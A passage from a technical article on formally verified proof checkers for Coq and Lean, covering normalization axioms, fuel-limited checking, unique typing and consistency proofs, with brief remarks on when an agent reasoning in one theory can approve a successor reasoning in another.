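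Suppose that a user has defined next as λn:nat. S n, where S is the constructor that adds one, and has a function that expects a proof of P (next 0). The user gives it a proof of P (S 0). To accept the application, the checker must establish that the two types are convertible. Somewhat simplified, the comparison runs like this:

| Step | Terms compared | What the algorithm does | Why the next call is legitimate |
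|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P (next 0) and P (S 0) | Finds P at the head of both and moves to the arguments | The position has moved forward |
| 2 | next 0 and S 0 | Finds different heads and unfolds the definition of next | P (next 0) has taken a step |
| 3 | (λn:nat. S n) 0 and S 0 | Applies the function to 0 | The whole term has taken another step |
| 4 | S 0 and S 0 | Finds S at the head of both and moves to the arguments | The position has moved forward |
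| 5 | 0 and 0 | Finds them identical and returns a proof that the types match | No further call |

If the user had supplied a proof of P (S (S 0)), step 5 would have compared 0 with S 0. These terms begin with different constructors and no reduction can change that, so the algorithm would have returned a proof that the types do not match. That proof relies on confluence, the property that terms reached by reducing the same term in different orders can always be reduced further to a common term. MetaCoq proves confluence without assuming normalization.

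The algorithm follows the heuristics of Coq's kernel and avoids fully reducing either side. In step 2 it unfolded `next` only because the heads differed. If both sides had begun with `next`, it would have compared their arguments first.

The checker may not run inside Coq because the first accessibility proof comes from an axiom. Coq unfolds a recursive function only when the relevant argument begins with a constructor, and an axiom has none, so the computation can get stuck. The researchers therefore extract the checker to OCaml. Extraction deletes the accessibility proofs and leaves a program that runs normally. OCaml rejected the code from the first extraction, so the team rewrote a definition. They then verified the step of extraction that erases types and proofs.

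Programmers who lack a termination proof often limit the number of steps a function may take, and they call this limit fuel. A checker with fuel could be sound without the normalization axiom, because each acceptance would rest on a finite number of reductions that the checker had actually performed. But any limit would force it to give up on some inputs. With the axiom, the checker always answers, and its rejections are as reliable as its acceptances. The guarantee of an answer is still partly theoretical. Roux (2025), in *Internal Proofs of Strong Normalization*, remarks that decidable type checking generally comes with potential run times that "strain the meaning of the word". Since a checker that runs forever accepts nothing, normalization matters less to someone who mainly fears false theorems than its place in MetaCoq suggests.

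### From assumptions to theorems

In 2020 normalization was one of several unproved assumptions.

| Property | Meaning | 2020 | Later development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confluence | Different reductions of a term lead back to a common term | proved | proved |
| Validity | If t has type T, then T is itself a well-formed type | assumed | proved |
| Subject reduction | Reducing a term preserves its type | assumed | proved, with an exception for co-inductive types |
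| Principality | Every typeable term has a smallest type | assumed | proved |
| Strengthening | Removing an unused variable from Γ does not affect typing | assumed | proved |
| Guard condition | The test for recursive definitions behaves as it should | assumed | assumed |
| Strong normalization | No well-typed term can reduce forever | assumed | assumed |

The exception for subject reduction comes from a known defect in Coq. Co-inductive types describe infinite objects such as endless streams, and Coq's original form of case analysis on them does not always preserve types, so MetaCoq's theorem excludes it. The 2020 version also assumed proof irrelevance, the principle that any two proofs of a proposition are equal. A year later, Sozeau named strong normalization as the only remaining axiom, though he counted the assumptions about the guard condition as part of it.

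The properties that MetaCoq proves are difficult to prove, but Gödel's theorem does not rule out proving them, because they do not imply consistency by themselves. PCUIC also makes the proofs easier by defining conversion on all terms, typed or not. This let the team prove confluence first, use it to show that Πx:A. B and Πx:A′. B′ are convertible only if A and A′ are and B and B′ are, and derive subject reduction from that. In some type theories only well-typed terms can be convertible, and proving subject reduction then usually needs much of the machinery of a normalization proof. Most of the remaining work went into case analysis on inductive types. As far as Sozeau knew, nobody had attempted the proof at this level of detail before, even on paper.

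A direct induction over typing derivations fails to prove strengthening, because a derivation of t : T may use a variable x that appears in neither t nor T. The rule for changing types allows an intermediate type such as (λy:A. T) x, which mentions x and reduces to T. Meven Lennon-Bertrand, a member of the team, solved the problem with a second set of rules that distinguishes the inputs of a judgment from its outputs. When these rules infer a type for t, that type can contain only variables that occur in t, so intermediate types that mention x cannot arise. Once he had proved the two sets of rules equivalent, strengthening and principality followed easily.

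MetaCoq's proof does not cover the guard condition, which its rules treat as an unspecified function, or oracle. In 2020 the researchers assumed, among other things, that a definition that satisfies the guard condition still satisfies it after reduction. They could not prove normalization in any case, so they saw some advantage in listing the properties any acceptable guard condition must have.

The project is still active, with a recent version published on June 16, 2026 (Rocq Prover, *rocq-metarocq-pcuic*, 2026). According to Gitpedia, the project's description still lists strong normalization as a postulate.

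### One level up

MetaCoq proves its results about the checker in Coq's theory, as PCUIC formalizes it, with the added axiom that the theory's well-typed terms strongly normalize.

One of those results is the consistency of C. The formal proof follows the usual informal argument from normalization. N provides the normal forms, and MetaCoq proves the other steps, which are subject reduction and canonicity. Canonicity is the property that a closed normal element of an inductive type begins with a constructor.

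As far as the program is concerned, C + N can do the same for itself. Adding an axiom to Coq means adding an entry to the list Σ, and the soundness and completeness theorems hold for every well-formed Σ, so they also apply to proofs that use N. This includes MetaCoq's own proofs, except where they use language features that the checker lacks.

The argument for consistency does not work for proofs that use N as an axiom, because canonicity is no longer guaranteed. N applies to the terms in these proofs, so they still normalize. But an axiom has no definition to unfold, so it behaves like a free variable during computation, and a free variable of type False is a well-typed normal form that does not begin with a constructor. If N led to a contradiction, the proof of False would have a normal form containing N as an unevaluated constant, and MetaCoq's theorems do not exclude this.

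C + N also cannot prove that everything C proves is true. Let Pr stand for provability in C, and suppose that C + N proved Pr(φ) → φ for every φ. Then it would prove

Pr(¬N) → ¬N

Since N is an axiom of C + N, it would follow that ¬Pr(¬N), meaning that C does not refute N. But this says that C + N is consistent, which C + N cannot prove if it is consistent. N is thus a weaker addition than the reflection axioms that could let an agent with theory T₁ approve a successor with T₀.

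N is still strong enough for some approvals. Suppose the agent at the dam only has to keep the town from ever flooding, according to a computable model of the river. The consistency of C is enough to make C's proofs about such a goal reliable. C + N proves that C is consistent, so it proves Pr(Good(b)) → Good(b) for every b. A parent that reasons in C + N could therefore approve a successor that reasons in C, but that successor, lacking N, could not approve another like itself. If the parent gives the successor N as well, the parent needs the consistency of C + N, which it cannot prove in C + N.

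Assuming the consistency of C + N as an axiom would allow one more approval, and each approval after that would need another such axiom. Proofs of normalization by other means show the same pattern. Sozeau notes that one can hope to prove the consistency of a theory with n universes only in a theory with n + 1. Barras proved normalization for a large fragment of Coq, but his proof relies on a constructive set theory with inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that the sets below one of them form a model of ordinary set theory.

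MetaCoq may eventually include this limit as a theorem about Coq itself. One part of the project, Quotation, aims to formally prove Löb's theorem. Its main ingredient is a function that turns a coded term into a code for that coded term, which is the counterpart of the property Pr(φ) → Pr(Pr(φ)). Slides on the site of EuroProofNet, a research network, list Quotation as a formalization of Löb's theorem, but Gitpedia's copy of the project description gives the theorem only as the goal. According to that description, the function is complete for arbitrary terms and still under construction for well-typed ones.

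### Code, theory and the guard condition

One objection is that MetaCoq assumes the hardest part, N. Anyone who doubts Coq presumably wants to know whether it is consistent, and consistency follows from N in a few lines.

Sozeau and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are what they call the Achilles heel of their work. They argue that the verified checker replaces the trusted code base that Coq users ordinarily rely on, the kernel, with what they call a trusted theory base, the rules of PCUIC and their assumed properties. If one of those properties were false, the checker might be wrong, but Coq's theory would also have a much more serious problem than a bug in a program.

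The difference in size is large. Winterhalter, another member of the team, puts the syntax and rules at about 500 lines, few enough for a person to read carefully, plus a specification of the guard condition and the normalization axiom. The rules also have a better record than the kernel, which has had bugs yearly. Sozeau wrote in 2021 that no one had found an inconsistency in the rules Coq had implemented over 30 years, except for a recent case in which a new axiom broke an implicit assumption of the guard checker.

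This seems right as an argument about code. The verified checker removes a kind of error that occurs regularly, and it relies on an assumption that most specialists already make whenever they use Coq. The objection is stronger when applied to the evidence for N, because the proofs that the team cites concern close relatives of PCUIC. A paper proof of consistency by Amin Timany and Sozeau covers a variant that replaces Coq's general recursive definitions with a more restricted form. Barras's normalization proof controls recursion by attaching sizes to types. To use it for PCUIC, Sozeau writes, someone would have to show that this method agrees with the guard condition or change PCUIC. So N is a well-supported conjecture about PCUIC, the theory that MetaCoq formalizes.

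The guard condition is also the part of the trusted theory base that least resembles a small, long-studied theory. As long as it is an oracle, N is the assumption that terms normalize under whatever test Coq's developers have implemented, and that test has been wrong. The release notes for Rocq 9.1 list a fix for a guard-checking error that had led to inconsistencies (Rocq Prover, 2025). If the test admits a proof of False, N is false, and the theorems that assume N give no guarantee. A proof in MetaCoq itself had relied on a hole in the guard checker, and the notes for MetaRocq's *v1.4 9.0.1* include its repair. Sozeau reported in 2021 that the team was working on a definition of the guard checker inside MetaCoq. With that definition, N would at least be a claim about fixed rules, which other researchers could try to prove in a stronger theory.

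## What happens in Lean, where normalization fails?

Lean is closely related to Coq, but it has no guard condition. When a user defines an inductive type, Lean's kernel generates a recursor for it, which is a function with fixed reduction rules. Recursive definitions must be translated into uses of recursors. A Lean version of MetaCoq would therefore need no oracle for the guard condition, but it could not assume normalization, because some well-typed Lean terms reduce forever.

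### A second kernel

Lean's developers wrote most of Lean 4 in Lean itself but kept the kernel in C++. Mario Carneiro, a maintainer of Lean's mathematical library Mathlib, translated that kernel into Lean and began to verify the translation. His 2026 paper, *Lean4Lean*, reports that the new kernel can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the C++ kernel. Checking Mathlib and the libraries it depends on took 58.8 minutes on a single thread, compared with 44.5 minutes for the C++ kernel.

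The MetaCoq team proved strong theorems about a checker that could not process most of Coq's standard library. Carneiro instead built a checker that matched Lean's real kernel first and left the proofs for later. Mathlib bans the one feature he omitted, which lets the kernel compile a program, run it and accept the result.

According to *Lean-for-Lean*, the project's documentation on Reservoir, the new kernel probably shares some bugs with the C++ kernel because it follows that code closely. This similarity makes it a weak cross-check but helps with verification, since the two programs do the same things in the same order and a proof about one is evidence about the other. One failed proof attempt has already led Carneiro to a soundness bug in Lean.

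### A proof that reduces forever

In 2008 Benjamin Werner conjectured that a type theory much like Lean's was normalizing. Abel and Coquand (2019), in *Failure of Normalization in Impredicative Type Theory with Proof-Irrelevant Propositional Equality*, refuted the conjecture with a term only a few lines long, which also works in Lean. It combines three features:

- Impredicativity: a proposition may quantify over all propositions, including itself.
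- Proof irrelevance: any two proofs of the same proposition count as equal.
- Elimination from proofs into data: a program may use certain proofs, such as proofs of equality, to produce elements of other types.

The function cast is an example of elimination. If e proves X = Y and x has type X, then cast e x has type Y. When X and Y are the same, cast e x reduces to x. Without proof irrelevance, a kernel would first reduce e to the basic proof that a thing equals itself. Lean has proof irrelevance, so any proof of X = X counts as equal to that basic proof, and the kernel only has to compare X with Y.

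Lean also has an axiom that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. Any two propositions with proofs are therefore equal. Now define

T = ∀A:Prop. A → A

E = T → T

id = λz:T. z

δ = λz:T. z E id z

ω = λA:Prop. λa:A. cast e δ

Ω = δ ω

where Prop is the universe of propositions and e is a proof of E = A.

T means that every proposition implies itself. In δ, z is a proof of T, and we can apply it to E, even though E mentions T, because T is impredicative. Then z E has type E → E, z E id has type E, and z E id z has type T. So δ has type E. In ω, id proves E and a proves A, so the axiom gives a proof e that E = A, and cast e δ proves A. Therefore ω has type T, and so does Ω.

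Ω reduces as follows:

δ ω

reduces to ω E id ω

which reduces to (cast e δ) ω, where e now proves E = E

which reduces to δ ω

Given E and id, ω returns δ, although one would expect a proof of T to return the a that it receives. Lean's rules permit this because δ and id prove the same proposition. In Coq's ordinary universe of propositions, the reduction would stop at the third line, because e comes from an axiom and never reduces to a constructor.

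Removing the axiom would not restore normalization. In another version of the example, Abel and Coquand use a variable h for a proof that all propositions are equal. The assumption is absurd, but a term that begins with λh is still well-typed, and reduction inside it never ends.

Lean's kernel can't always ignore such loops, because it sometimes has to reduce proofs. Carneiro defines a proposition Foo with one constructor, which takes a proof of T. Lean allows a function that takes a proof of Foo and returns the number 1, and Ω can turn a simple proof of Foo into a second one that reduces forever. To confirm that the function returns 1 for that second proof, the kernel keeps reducing the proof until the constructor appears, which never happens.

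None of this makes Lean inconsistent, since a theory can be consistent without normalizing. The term Ω proves T, which also has the short proof λA. λa. a.

### Adding the false axiom

If MetaCoq's axiom that every well-typed term is accessible were added to a formalization of Lean, Lean could refute it. The derivation of Ω : T and the reductions from Ω back to Ω are finite, so Lean can verify them step by step. Induction on accessibility then shows that Ω is not accessible. The axiom implies that it is, so the extended theory proves every statement, including both that the checker is correct and that it is incorrect.

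Assuming only that every term can reach a normal form by some sequence of reductions would not help. Abel and Coquand point out that Ω cannot even reach a weak head normal form, in which only the outermost part of a term needs to have finished reducing.

A false axiom of consistency would do less damage than a false axiom of normalization. If "T is consistent" is false, then T already proves everything and the axiom adds nothing. Normalization is a stronger claim than consistency, so it can be false of a consistent theory, and adding it as an axiom can then make that theory inconsistent. A designer who needs only consistency takes an unnecessary risk by assuming normalization.

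Experience with a system may not reveal that such an axiom is false. Werner knew these theories well, and no proof in Mathlib makes Lean4Lean exceed its modest limit on nested calls. Someone who judged the axiom by ordinary proofs would have found it plausible.

The example does not refute MetaCoq's assumption. PCUIC omits Coq's proof-irrelevant universe SProp, and Coq itself does not let programs use an equality proof in SProp to produce ordinary data. Abel and Coquand cite Gaëtan Gilbert's formal proof that a theory with this restriction and without impredicativity normalizes. They list the impredicative case as open.

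### A checker that may give up

Like Coq, Lean requires a reason why the calls of a recursive function end. The functions in Lean's kernel call one another in circles, and some of these computations really are endless. Carneiro found that four functions are enough to break all the circles. One infers types, one compares terms, and two reduce them. Lean4Lean limits their nested calls with fuel. Write checkₙ for the checker with n units of fuel:

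- check₀ always reports that it has run out of fuel.
- checkₙ₊₁ runs the kernel's code and uses checkₙ wherever that code makes a recursive call to one of the four functions.

Each checkₙ is a total function because n decreases with every nested call. Lean4Lean sets n to 1,000, which Carneiro found sufficient for Mathlib. The limit applies to nesting depth, so the checker can make far more than 1,000 calls in total. On Ω, the checker reaches the limit and reports an error.

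The guarantee that Carneiro wants is implementation correctness:

for every n, if checkₙ(t) = A, then ⊢ t : A

The proof is by induction on n. For n = 0 there is nothing to prove, because check₀ never returns a type. For the inductive step, we assume that every answer from checkₙ is right and show that the kernel's code gives right answers when all the answers from its recursive calls are right. We never have to show that some amount of fuel is enough for the check to finish. The guarantee doesn't imply consistency, so Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Lean from proving the guarantee.

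A rejection is much less informative, because the term may be wrong, the fuel may have run out, or the comparison procedure may have missed an equality that the rules allow. More fuel would not solve the last problem. As Abel and Coquand recount, Carneiro showed in 2019 that no algorithm can decide equality in Lean's theory, because Lean combines proof irrelevance with elimination from proofs of accessibility. Lean therefore cannot have a completeness theorem like MetaCoq's.

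### What Carneiro has verified

In the 2024 version of *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro stated the typing rules and proved basic facts about them, but only began to connect them to the program. The 2026 version verifies the main body of the type checker, apart from the gaps described below.

| Function | Task | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| inferType | Find the type of a term | If it returns A for t, the rules give t the type A |
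| isDefEqCore | Compare two well-typed terms | If it returns true, the terms are equal under the rules |
| whnf and whnfCore | Reduce a well-typed term until its outermost part is in normal form | Any result is equal to the original term under the rules |

These theorems concern a fixed list of definitions. A working kernel also has to add new definitions and theorems to the list, and Carneiro has not yet verified the function that does this or the treatment of inductive types. Lean4Lean handles inductive types in practice, but the formal rules do not yet specify what a valid inductive definition adds to the theory. Lean uses an inductive type's recursor where Coq uses recursive definitions and the guard condition, so both projects have an unverified part in their treatment of recursion.

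Carneiro's proof also relies on an assumption that is false as stated. The kernel stores a 20-bit number with each term, recording how far outside the term its variables reach, and the proof assumes that this number is always right. Lean can prove that the number is less than 2²⁰, which refutes the assumption for any term whose variables reach further. The real program crashes before it can build such a term, but Lean's logic does not take the crash into account. Formally, the theorems currently depend on an assumption from which anything can be proved, so a reader has to judge whether Carneiro uses it only for terms the program can build. He thinks it would be reasonable to fix this by hiding the low-level definition from Lean's logic and reasoning about a model of it.

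### The error in the proof of unique typing

The verification also depends on a conjecture, unique typing:

if Γ ⊢ t : A and Γ ⊢ t : B, then A and B are equal under the rules

The kernel records which terms it has found equal. If it has found s equal to t and t equal to u, it treats s and u as equal without comparing them. The rules allow this step only if both equalities hold at the same type. The step could fail if t had two unrelated types, but unique typing prevents t from having them.

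Coq's larger universes include the types in the smaller ones, so a Coq term can have several types, and MetaCoq uses principality instead of unique typing. MetaCoq's definition of conversion on untyped terms also doesn't work for Lean. Two Lean terms can be equal just because they prove the same proposition, so equality depends on typing. Typing also depends on equality, because a term of one type also has any type equal to it.

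*The Type Theory of Lean* (Carneiro, 2019), a master's thesis, gave an informal proof of unique typing. The proof assigned levels to derivations and used induction on the level to avoid circular reasoning. One lemma required that substituting a term with a level-j derivation into a level-i derivation would give a derivation of level at most max(i, j). The level can be as high as i + j, so the induction hypothesis may not apply. Carneiro had said in an earlier discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2018) that the proof was subtle enough that formalizing it might be a good idea, and he found the gap when he formalized it.

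The thesis uses unique typing to build a set-theoretic model of Lean, from which consistency follows. It also describes ways to build the model without unique typing, so the error does not affect the consistency result. But the proof that the checker is correct needs unique typing in some form.

Carneiro (2025) wrote in his June slides, *Lean4Lean*, that he had put aside the problem of proving unique typing and marked the statement with "sorry", a Lean keyword that accepts a claim without proof. He asked other type theorists to take it up. The 2026 paper still lists unique typing as a conjecture that he believes. He mentions attaching explicit types to every part of a term as one approach. This makes unique typing nearly trivial, but it requires a proof that ordinary terms translate correctly into the annotated ones, which is much the same problem.

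Unlike normalization in MetaCoq, unique typing may be provable inside the system. It concerns only which terms and types the rules make equal. Carneiro noted in the Zulip Chat Archive that it is weaker than soundness and that his attempted proof did not assume any inaccessible cardinals. An inconsistent type theory could also have unique typing, so proving it would not by itself prove consistency.

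### Consistency from outside Lean

Carneiro's consistency argument translates Lean into set theory. Types become sets, and terms become their elements. A proposition becomes the empty set if it is false and the one-element set {•} if it is true. Every proof becomes •, so proof irrelevance holds automatically. Function types become sets of functions, and each universe above Prop becomes the collection of all sets below some inaccessible cardinal. These collections must be very large to contain every type that Lean's rules can build from types already in them.

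The main theorem, as Carneiro presents it, is that for every derivation of t : A there is a number k such that, if k inaccessible cardinals exist, the set-theoretic value of t is an element of the value of A. The value of False is the empty set, so no term can have type False. This argument doesn't use reduction. Ω and every term on its loop have the value •, so each step of the endless reduction corresponds to the equation • = •.

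Different derivations may need different values of k, and no finite value is enough for all of them. The assumption is therefore standard set theory plus, for each number n, an axiom that n inaccessible cardinals exist. Lean can in turn build models of set theory with any given finite number of inaccessibles, so Lean is consistent if and only if this set theory is. Like Coq, Lean should be able to prove the consistency of any fragment with a fixed number of universes by using higher ones, but not the consistency of the whole system.

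This argument needs more work before it covers Lean 4. Carneiro's thesis covered an earlier version of Lean, and according to the 2026 paper, changes to inductive types and structures mean the soundness proof no longer applies directly, though other work covers some of the changes. Carneiro (2026) states in the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean*, that nobody has formalized the soundness proof.

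Consistency also wouldn't guarantee that Lean's theorems are true, since a consistent theory can prove false statements about numbers. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean and set theory with inaccessibles have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Someone who believes the set theory is right about numbers should therefore believe a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, provided the proof follows Lean's rules. Bresolin and Mamino have formalized one direction of their result in Lean. The proof of the other direction uses Carneiro's model.

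### Two designs compared

| | MetaCoq | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Why the checker stops | Normalization, as an axiom | A limit of 1,000 nested calls |
| Meaning of a rejection | The rules do not allow the term | The checker did not find a derivation |
| Unproved claims about the theory | Normalization and properties of the guard condition | Unique typing and the rules for inductive types |
| Source of the consistency claim | Follows from the normalization axiom | A separate argument in set theory |

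MetaCoq's design is better for users who need to rely on a rejection, for instance because their program takes a different action when two types do not match. Most users of a proof assistant mainly want to avoid accepting false theorems. If the checker gives up on a correct proof, they can usually break it into smaller steps and try again. For them, fuel provides the more important half of MetaCoq's guarantee, that accepted proofs are correct, without assuming normalization, which the theory cannot prove and which might be false. MetaCoq's proofs are much further along, but not because of a limit in the fuel-based design.

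A parent agent that reasons in Lean could use a finished Lean4Lean to prove that its successor acts only on claims derivable from Lean's rules. The parent would need the set-theoretic argument for all of Lean's universes at once to conclude that those claims are true, and that argument requires a theory stronger than Lean.

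## How much self-trust can be had from a weaker theory?

A designer who has no stronger theory, or does not want to rely on one, can claim less. The designer can verify a smaller theory than the one used for the proof, leave out an axiom, prove a weaker property of the same theory, or cover only proofs up to some limit. Gödel's theorem allows all of these without new axioms, but each leaves a different part of the original question open.

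### Verifying a smaller theory

Barras and Werner were, as far as they knew, the first to formalize a normalization proof for the Calculus of Constructions. Their checker for this fragment of Coq therefore needs no normalization axiom.

A plain induction on typing derivations is not enough for the proof. Even if t and u both reach normal forms, t u may reduce forever, as δ ω does in Lean although neither δ nor ω reduces on its own. The usual remedy is a logical relation, which strengthens the claim. It assigns to each type A a set ⟦A⟧ of well-behaved terms, with this clause for functions:

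⟦A → B⟧ = the terms t such that t u is in ⟦B⟧ for every u in ⟦A⟧

The proof then has two parts:

1. Every term in ⟦A⟧ strongly normalizes.
2. Every term of type A is in ⟦A⟧.

In part 2, an application t u is no longer difficult, because the clause for A → B already puts it in ⟦B⟧. The difficult case is now λx:A. t, which requires showing that t[u/x] is in ⟦B⟧ for every u in ⟦A⟧. The induction therefore covers t with its free variables replaced by any members of the sets for their types. Replacing each variable with itself gives the result for t.

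In the Calculus of Constructions, a type may quantify over all propositions, so a variable for a proposition has to stand for any set that could serve as some ⟦A⟧. Following the logician Jean-Yves Girard, Barras and Werner allow every set X of terms that meets three conditions:

- Every term in X strongly normalizes.
- If t is in X and t reduces to u, then u is in X.
- If t is not a λ-term and every term to which it reduces in one step is in X, then t is in X.

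The calculus also has functions from types to types, which must be interpreted as functions from sets to sets, and so on at higher levels. Barras and Werner define these spaces of interpretations by recursion on the shape of the type-level function. Coq allows this because it has inductive types. The Calculus of Constructions has none, so the proof uses strength that the calculus itself lacks.

The extracted checker accepted a proof of Newman's lemma, a theorem about confluence, and ran about four times as fast as the Coq of the time, not counting parsing. It does not support definitions, so Barras and Werner entered each defined constant as an axiom and added a second axiom that whatever holds of the intended value holds of the constant. The fragment it checks also lacks Coq's hierarchy of universes.

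Inductive types complicate the method because a type can then depend on the result of a computation. A function F might return the type of numbers for 0 and a type of functions for 1, so ⟦F n⟧ depends on what n reduces to. Barras and Werner could ignore terms when they interpreted types, but Arthur Adjedj and four colleagues had to consider them in *Martin-Löf à la Coq* because their theory has numbers, pairs, equality types, an empty type and one universe. They therefore define the reducible types and the reducible terms of each type together. For example, a term is reducible at the type of numbers if it reduces to 0, to S u with u reducible, or to an expression stuck on a variable. At the empty type, a term is reducible only if it reduces to an expression stuck on a variable. A closed term has no free variable to be stuck on, so the empty type has no closed element.

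The development is about 30,000 lines long and uses no axioms. Its checker is sound and complete, and it always terminates. The object theory leaves out further universes, Coq's impredicative Prop, and general inductive types, along with the case analysis and guarded recursion that Coq users write. Adjedj's team hopes to prove MetaCoq's normalization axiom for part of the language, but this will take some work because MetaCoq defines conversion on untyped terms and their theory defines it on typed ones. For now, neither this checker nor Barras and Werner's can check its own correctness proof, because the proof uses features that the object theory lacks.

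### Removing an axiom or adding one

Harrison brought the two theories much closer together. HOL Light's axiom of infinity asserts that a type named ind has a function to itself that is one-to-one but misses some element, which is possible only if ind is infinite. No other rule or axiom gives any specific information about ind. Harrison used HOL Light to prove two theorems:

- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.
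- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.

Both proofs build a model that assigns a set to each type, and the set for σ → τ contains all functions from the set for σ to the set for τ. Without the axiom of infinity, the set for ind can have one element and the set for bool two. Then bool → bool has 4 elements, (bool → bool) → bool has 16, and every other type is finite too. A countably infinite universe can contain all these sets, and full HOL can construct one. Harrison proved by induction on derivations that every theorem is true in the model, so ⊥, which is false there, is not a theorem.

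Full HOL needs an infinite set for ind, such as the whole numbers. The type ind → bool then corresponds to the set of all sets of whole numbers, (ind → bool) → bool to the set of all sets of those, and so on, with each set larger than the one before. HOL has a type for every step but cannot prove that any one set is large enough to contain them all. Axiom I supplies such a set. It is larger than the set of whole numbers, and whenever it is larger than a set s, it is also larger than the set of all subsets of s. Standard set theory proves that such sets exist, so I is a far weaker assumption than the inaccessible cardinals in Carneiro's model of Lean or in the version of HOL that Fallenstein and Kumar use.

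The theorem without I is weak as a claim about mathematics, because HOL without infinity cannot prove that anything infinite exists, so its users would have no type of whole numbers. But it is nearly as good a test of the code as the other theorem, because both versions of HOL use the same functions for substitution and renaming.

Harrison gives an example of what these functions must prevent. HOL treats variables with the same name but different types as different variables. In λx:bool. x:α, the second x is therefore free, and the function is constant. If a user replaces the type variable α by bool and the kernel forgets to rename anything, the constant function turns into λx:bool. x, the identity. This would soon lead to a contradiction:

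1. (λx:bool. x:α) y = x:α, because the function is constant.
2. (λx:bool. x) y = x, from line 1 by replacing α with bool and not renaming.
3. y = x, because the left side of line 2 reduces to y.

Line 3 holds for any truth values y and x, including true and false. The derivation does not involve infinity, so the consistency of HOL without infinity is enough to show that the code Harrison modeled does not have this bug.

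His model omits the mechanisms for defining new constants and types. The logical error in early versions of HOL was in the rule for defining constants, so his theorems would not have ruled it out. He also knew that OCaml, the kernel's programming language, let programs change strings after creating them, which weakened the kernel's protection of its terms and types.

### Proving the checker correct without normalization

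Designers who want to keep all of Coq or Lean can instead ask how much of a checker's correctness depends on normalization. Lennon-Bertrand (2025) worked this out in *What Does It Take to Certify a Conversion Checker?* for the type theory he had formalized with Adjedj's team. A conversion checker is the part of a type checker that decides whether two types or terms are convertible.

| Claim about the conversion checker | Properties of the theory that suffice |
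|---|---|
| When it answers yes, the terms are convertible | Injectivity of type constructors |
| When it answers no, they are not convertible | Injectivity of type constructors and of term constructors |
| It always answers | Injectivity of type constructors, and normalization |

MetaCoq derives subject reduction from the injectivity of type constructors, which means that Πx:A. B and Πx:A′. B′ are convertible only if A is convertible with A′ and B with B′. Lennon-Bertrand combines injectivity with the requirement that types of different forms, such as a function type and the type of numbers, are never convertible. Neither property is obvious, because two types may be convertible only through a long chain of intermediate types.

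A checker relies on injectivity whenever it reduces (λx:A. t) u to t[u/x]. The function λx:A. t has a type Πx:A. B, which the rules may have converted to Πx:A′. B′ before applying the function to u. In that case u has type A′, but the reduction substitutes it for x, which has type A. Injectivity guarantees that A and A′ are convertible. If they were not, a well-typed term could reduce to an ill-typed one, and the checker's later results about that term would be meaningless.

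Injectivity does not imply consistency, because it holds under any list of assumptions, including one with a variable of the empty type. With such a variable, every type has an element, yet function types are still not convertible to the type of numbers. Gödel's theorem therefore does not stop a theory from proving its own injectivity. Lennon-Bertrand points out that even a metatheory weaker than the object theory can prove it, citing work by Thierry Coquand and Simon Huber on a very similar type theory. His own formal proof still derives injectivity from the logical relation and its extra universes. The proof shows what each claim depends on, but the verification as a whole has not yet moved to a weaker theory.

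A program that runs forever on every input would also satisfy the claim about yes answers. Lennon-Bertrand rules this out by proving, again without using normalization, that the checker returns yes whenever there is a derivation in an algorithmic version of the conversion rules.

Rejections are harder to justify, especially for checkers like those of Coq and Lean, which compare terms without tracking their types. Their rejections are correct only if two terms stuck on variables are convertible exactly when their structures match. Types whose elements are all convertible violate this condition, since two different variables of such a type are convertible. Every proposition in Lean is such a type, so the result about rejections does not apply directly to Lean. Even for the simpler theory, Lennon-Bertrand's proof of the required property compares two checkers, and part of that comparison uses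 normalization.

For accepted proofs, the result supports Carneiro's decision to do without normalization in Lean4Lean, though it concerns a simpler theory.

### One fragment at a time

Every proof uses only finitely many axioms and universes. A strong theory can often prove the consistency of each fragment of itself that a proof could use, even though it cannot prove this for all fragments at once.

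Peano arithmetic has an induction axiom for each formula. Let Sₙ be the fragment with induction only for formulas that have at most n alternations between "for all" and "there exists". Together, these fragments make up Peano arithmetic. For each particular n, Peano arithmetic proves that Sₙ does not prove 0 = 1. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) describes how Sergei Artemov uses an infinite series of theorems like these to revive part of David Hilbert's program, which had called for a single proof that mathematics is consistent.

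The proof for S₃, for example, uses a formula that defines truth for sentences no more complex than the axioms of S₃. Tarski's theorem rules out a formula that defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but not one for sentences of limited complexity. Suppose S₃ proved 0 = 1. A standard method of rearranging proofs then gives a proof of 0 = 1 in which no line is more complex than the axioms. By induction on the length of this proof, every line is true, but 0 = 1 is false. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument, but S₃ cannot, because the induction concerns a formula too complex for S₃.

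The same argument works for any number in place of 3, and Peano arithmetic can verify that it does. Peano arithmetic therefore proves

for every n, Pr(Sₙ is consistent)

but it does not prove

for every n, Sₙ is consistent

Any contradiction in Peano arithmetic would appear in some Sₙ, so the statement without Pr amounts to the consistency of Peano arithmetic. To remove Pr, Peano arithmetic would need a reflection principle for itself.

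In type theory, the fragments differ in how many universes they have. Ideally, a normalization proof would need only one more universe in the metatheory than the theory itself has. For a theory with n universes, the definitions in *Martin-Löf à la Coq* need n + 2, and its formal proof uses n + 4.

With n = 1, the object theory has a single universe U, whose elements are the small types, meaning those that do not mention U. The team defines reducibility once for the small types and once for all types:

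| Types covered | Universe of the predicates for reducible terms | Universe of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Small types | Typeᵢ | Typeᵢ₊₁ |
| All types, including U | Typeᵢ₊₁ | Typeᵢ₊₂ |

A term is reducible as an element of U if it is a reducible small type. The predicate for U therefore contains the whole definition for small types. That definition is in Typeᵢ₊₁, so everything in the lower row moves up one universe, which accounts for three universes. The other two let the team reuse the same definitions for both rows. A second universe in the object theory would add another row, and the team sees no theoretical obstacle to adding any finite number. But Coq does not allow a definition in which the number of rows is a variable. By Gödel's theorem, a single proof for every number of universes needs a metatheory stronger than all the theories it covers.

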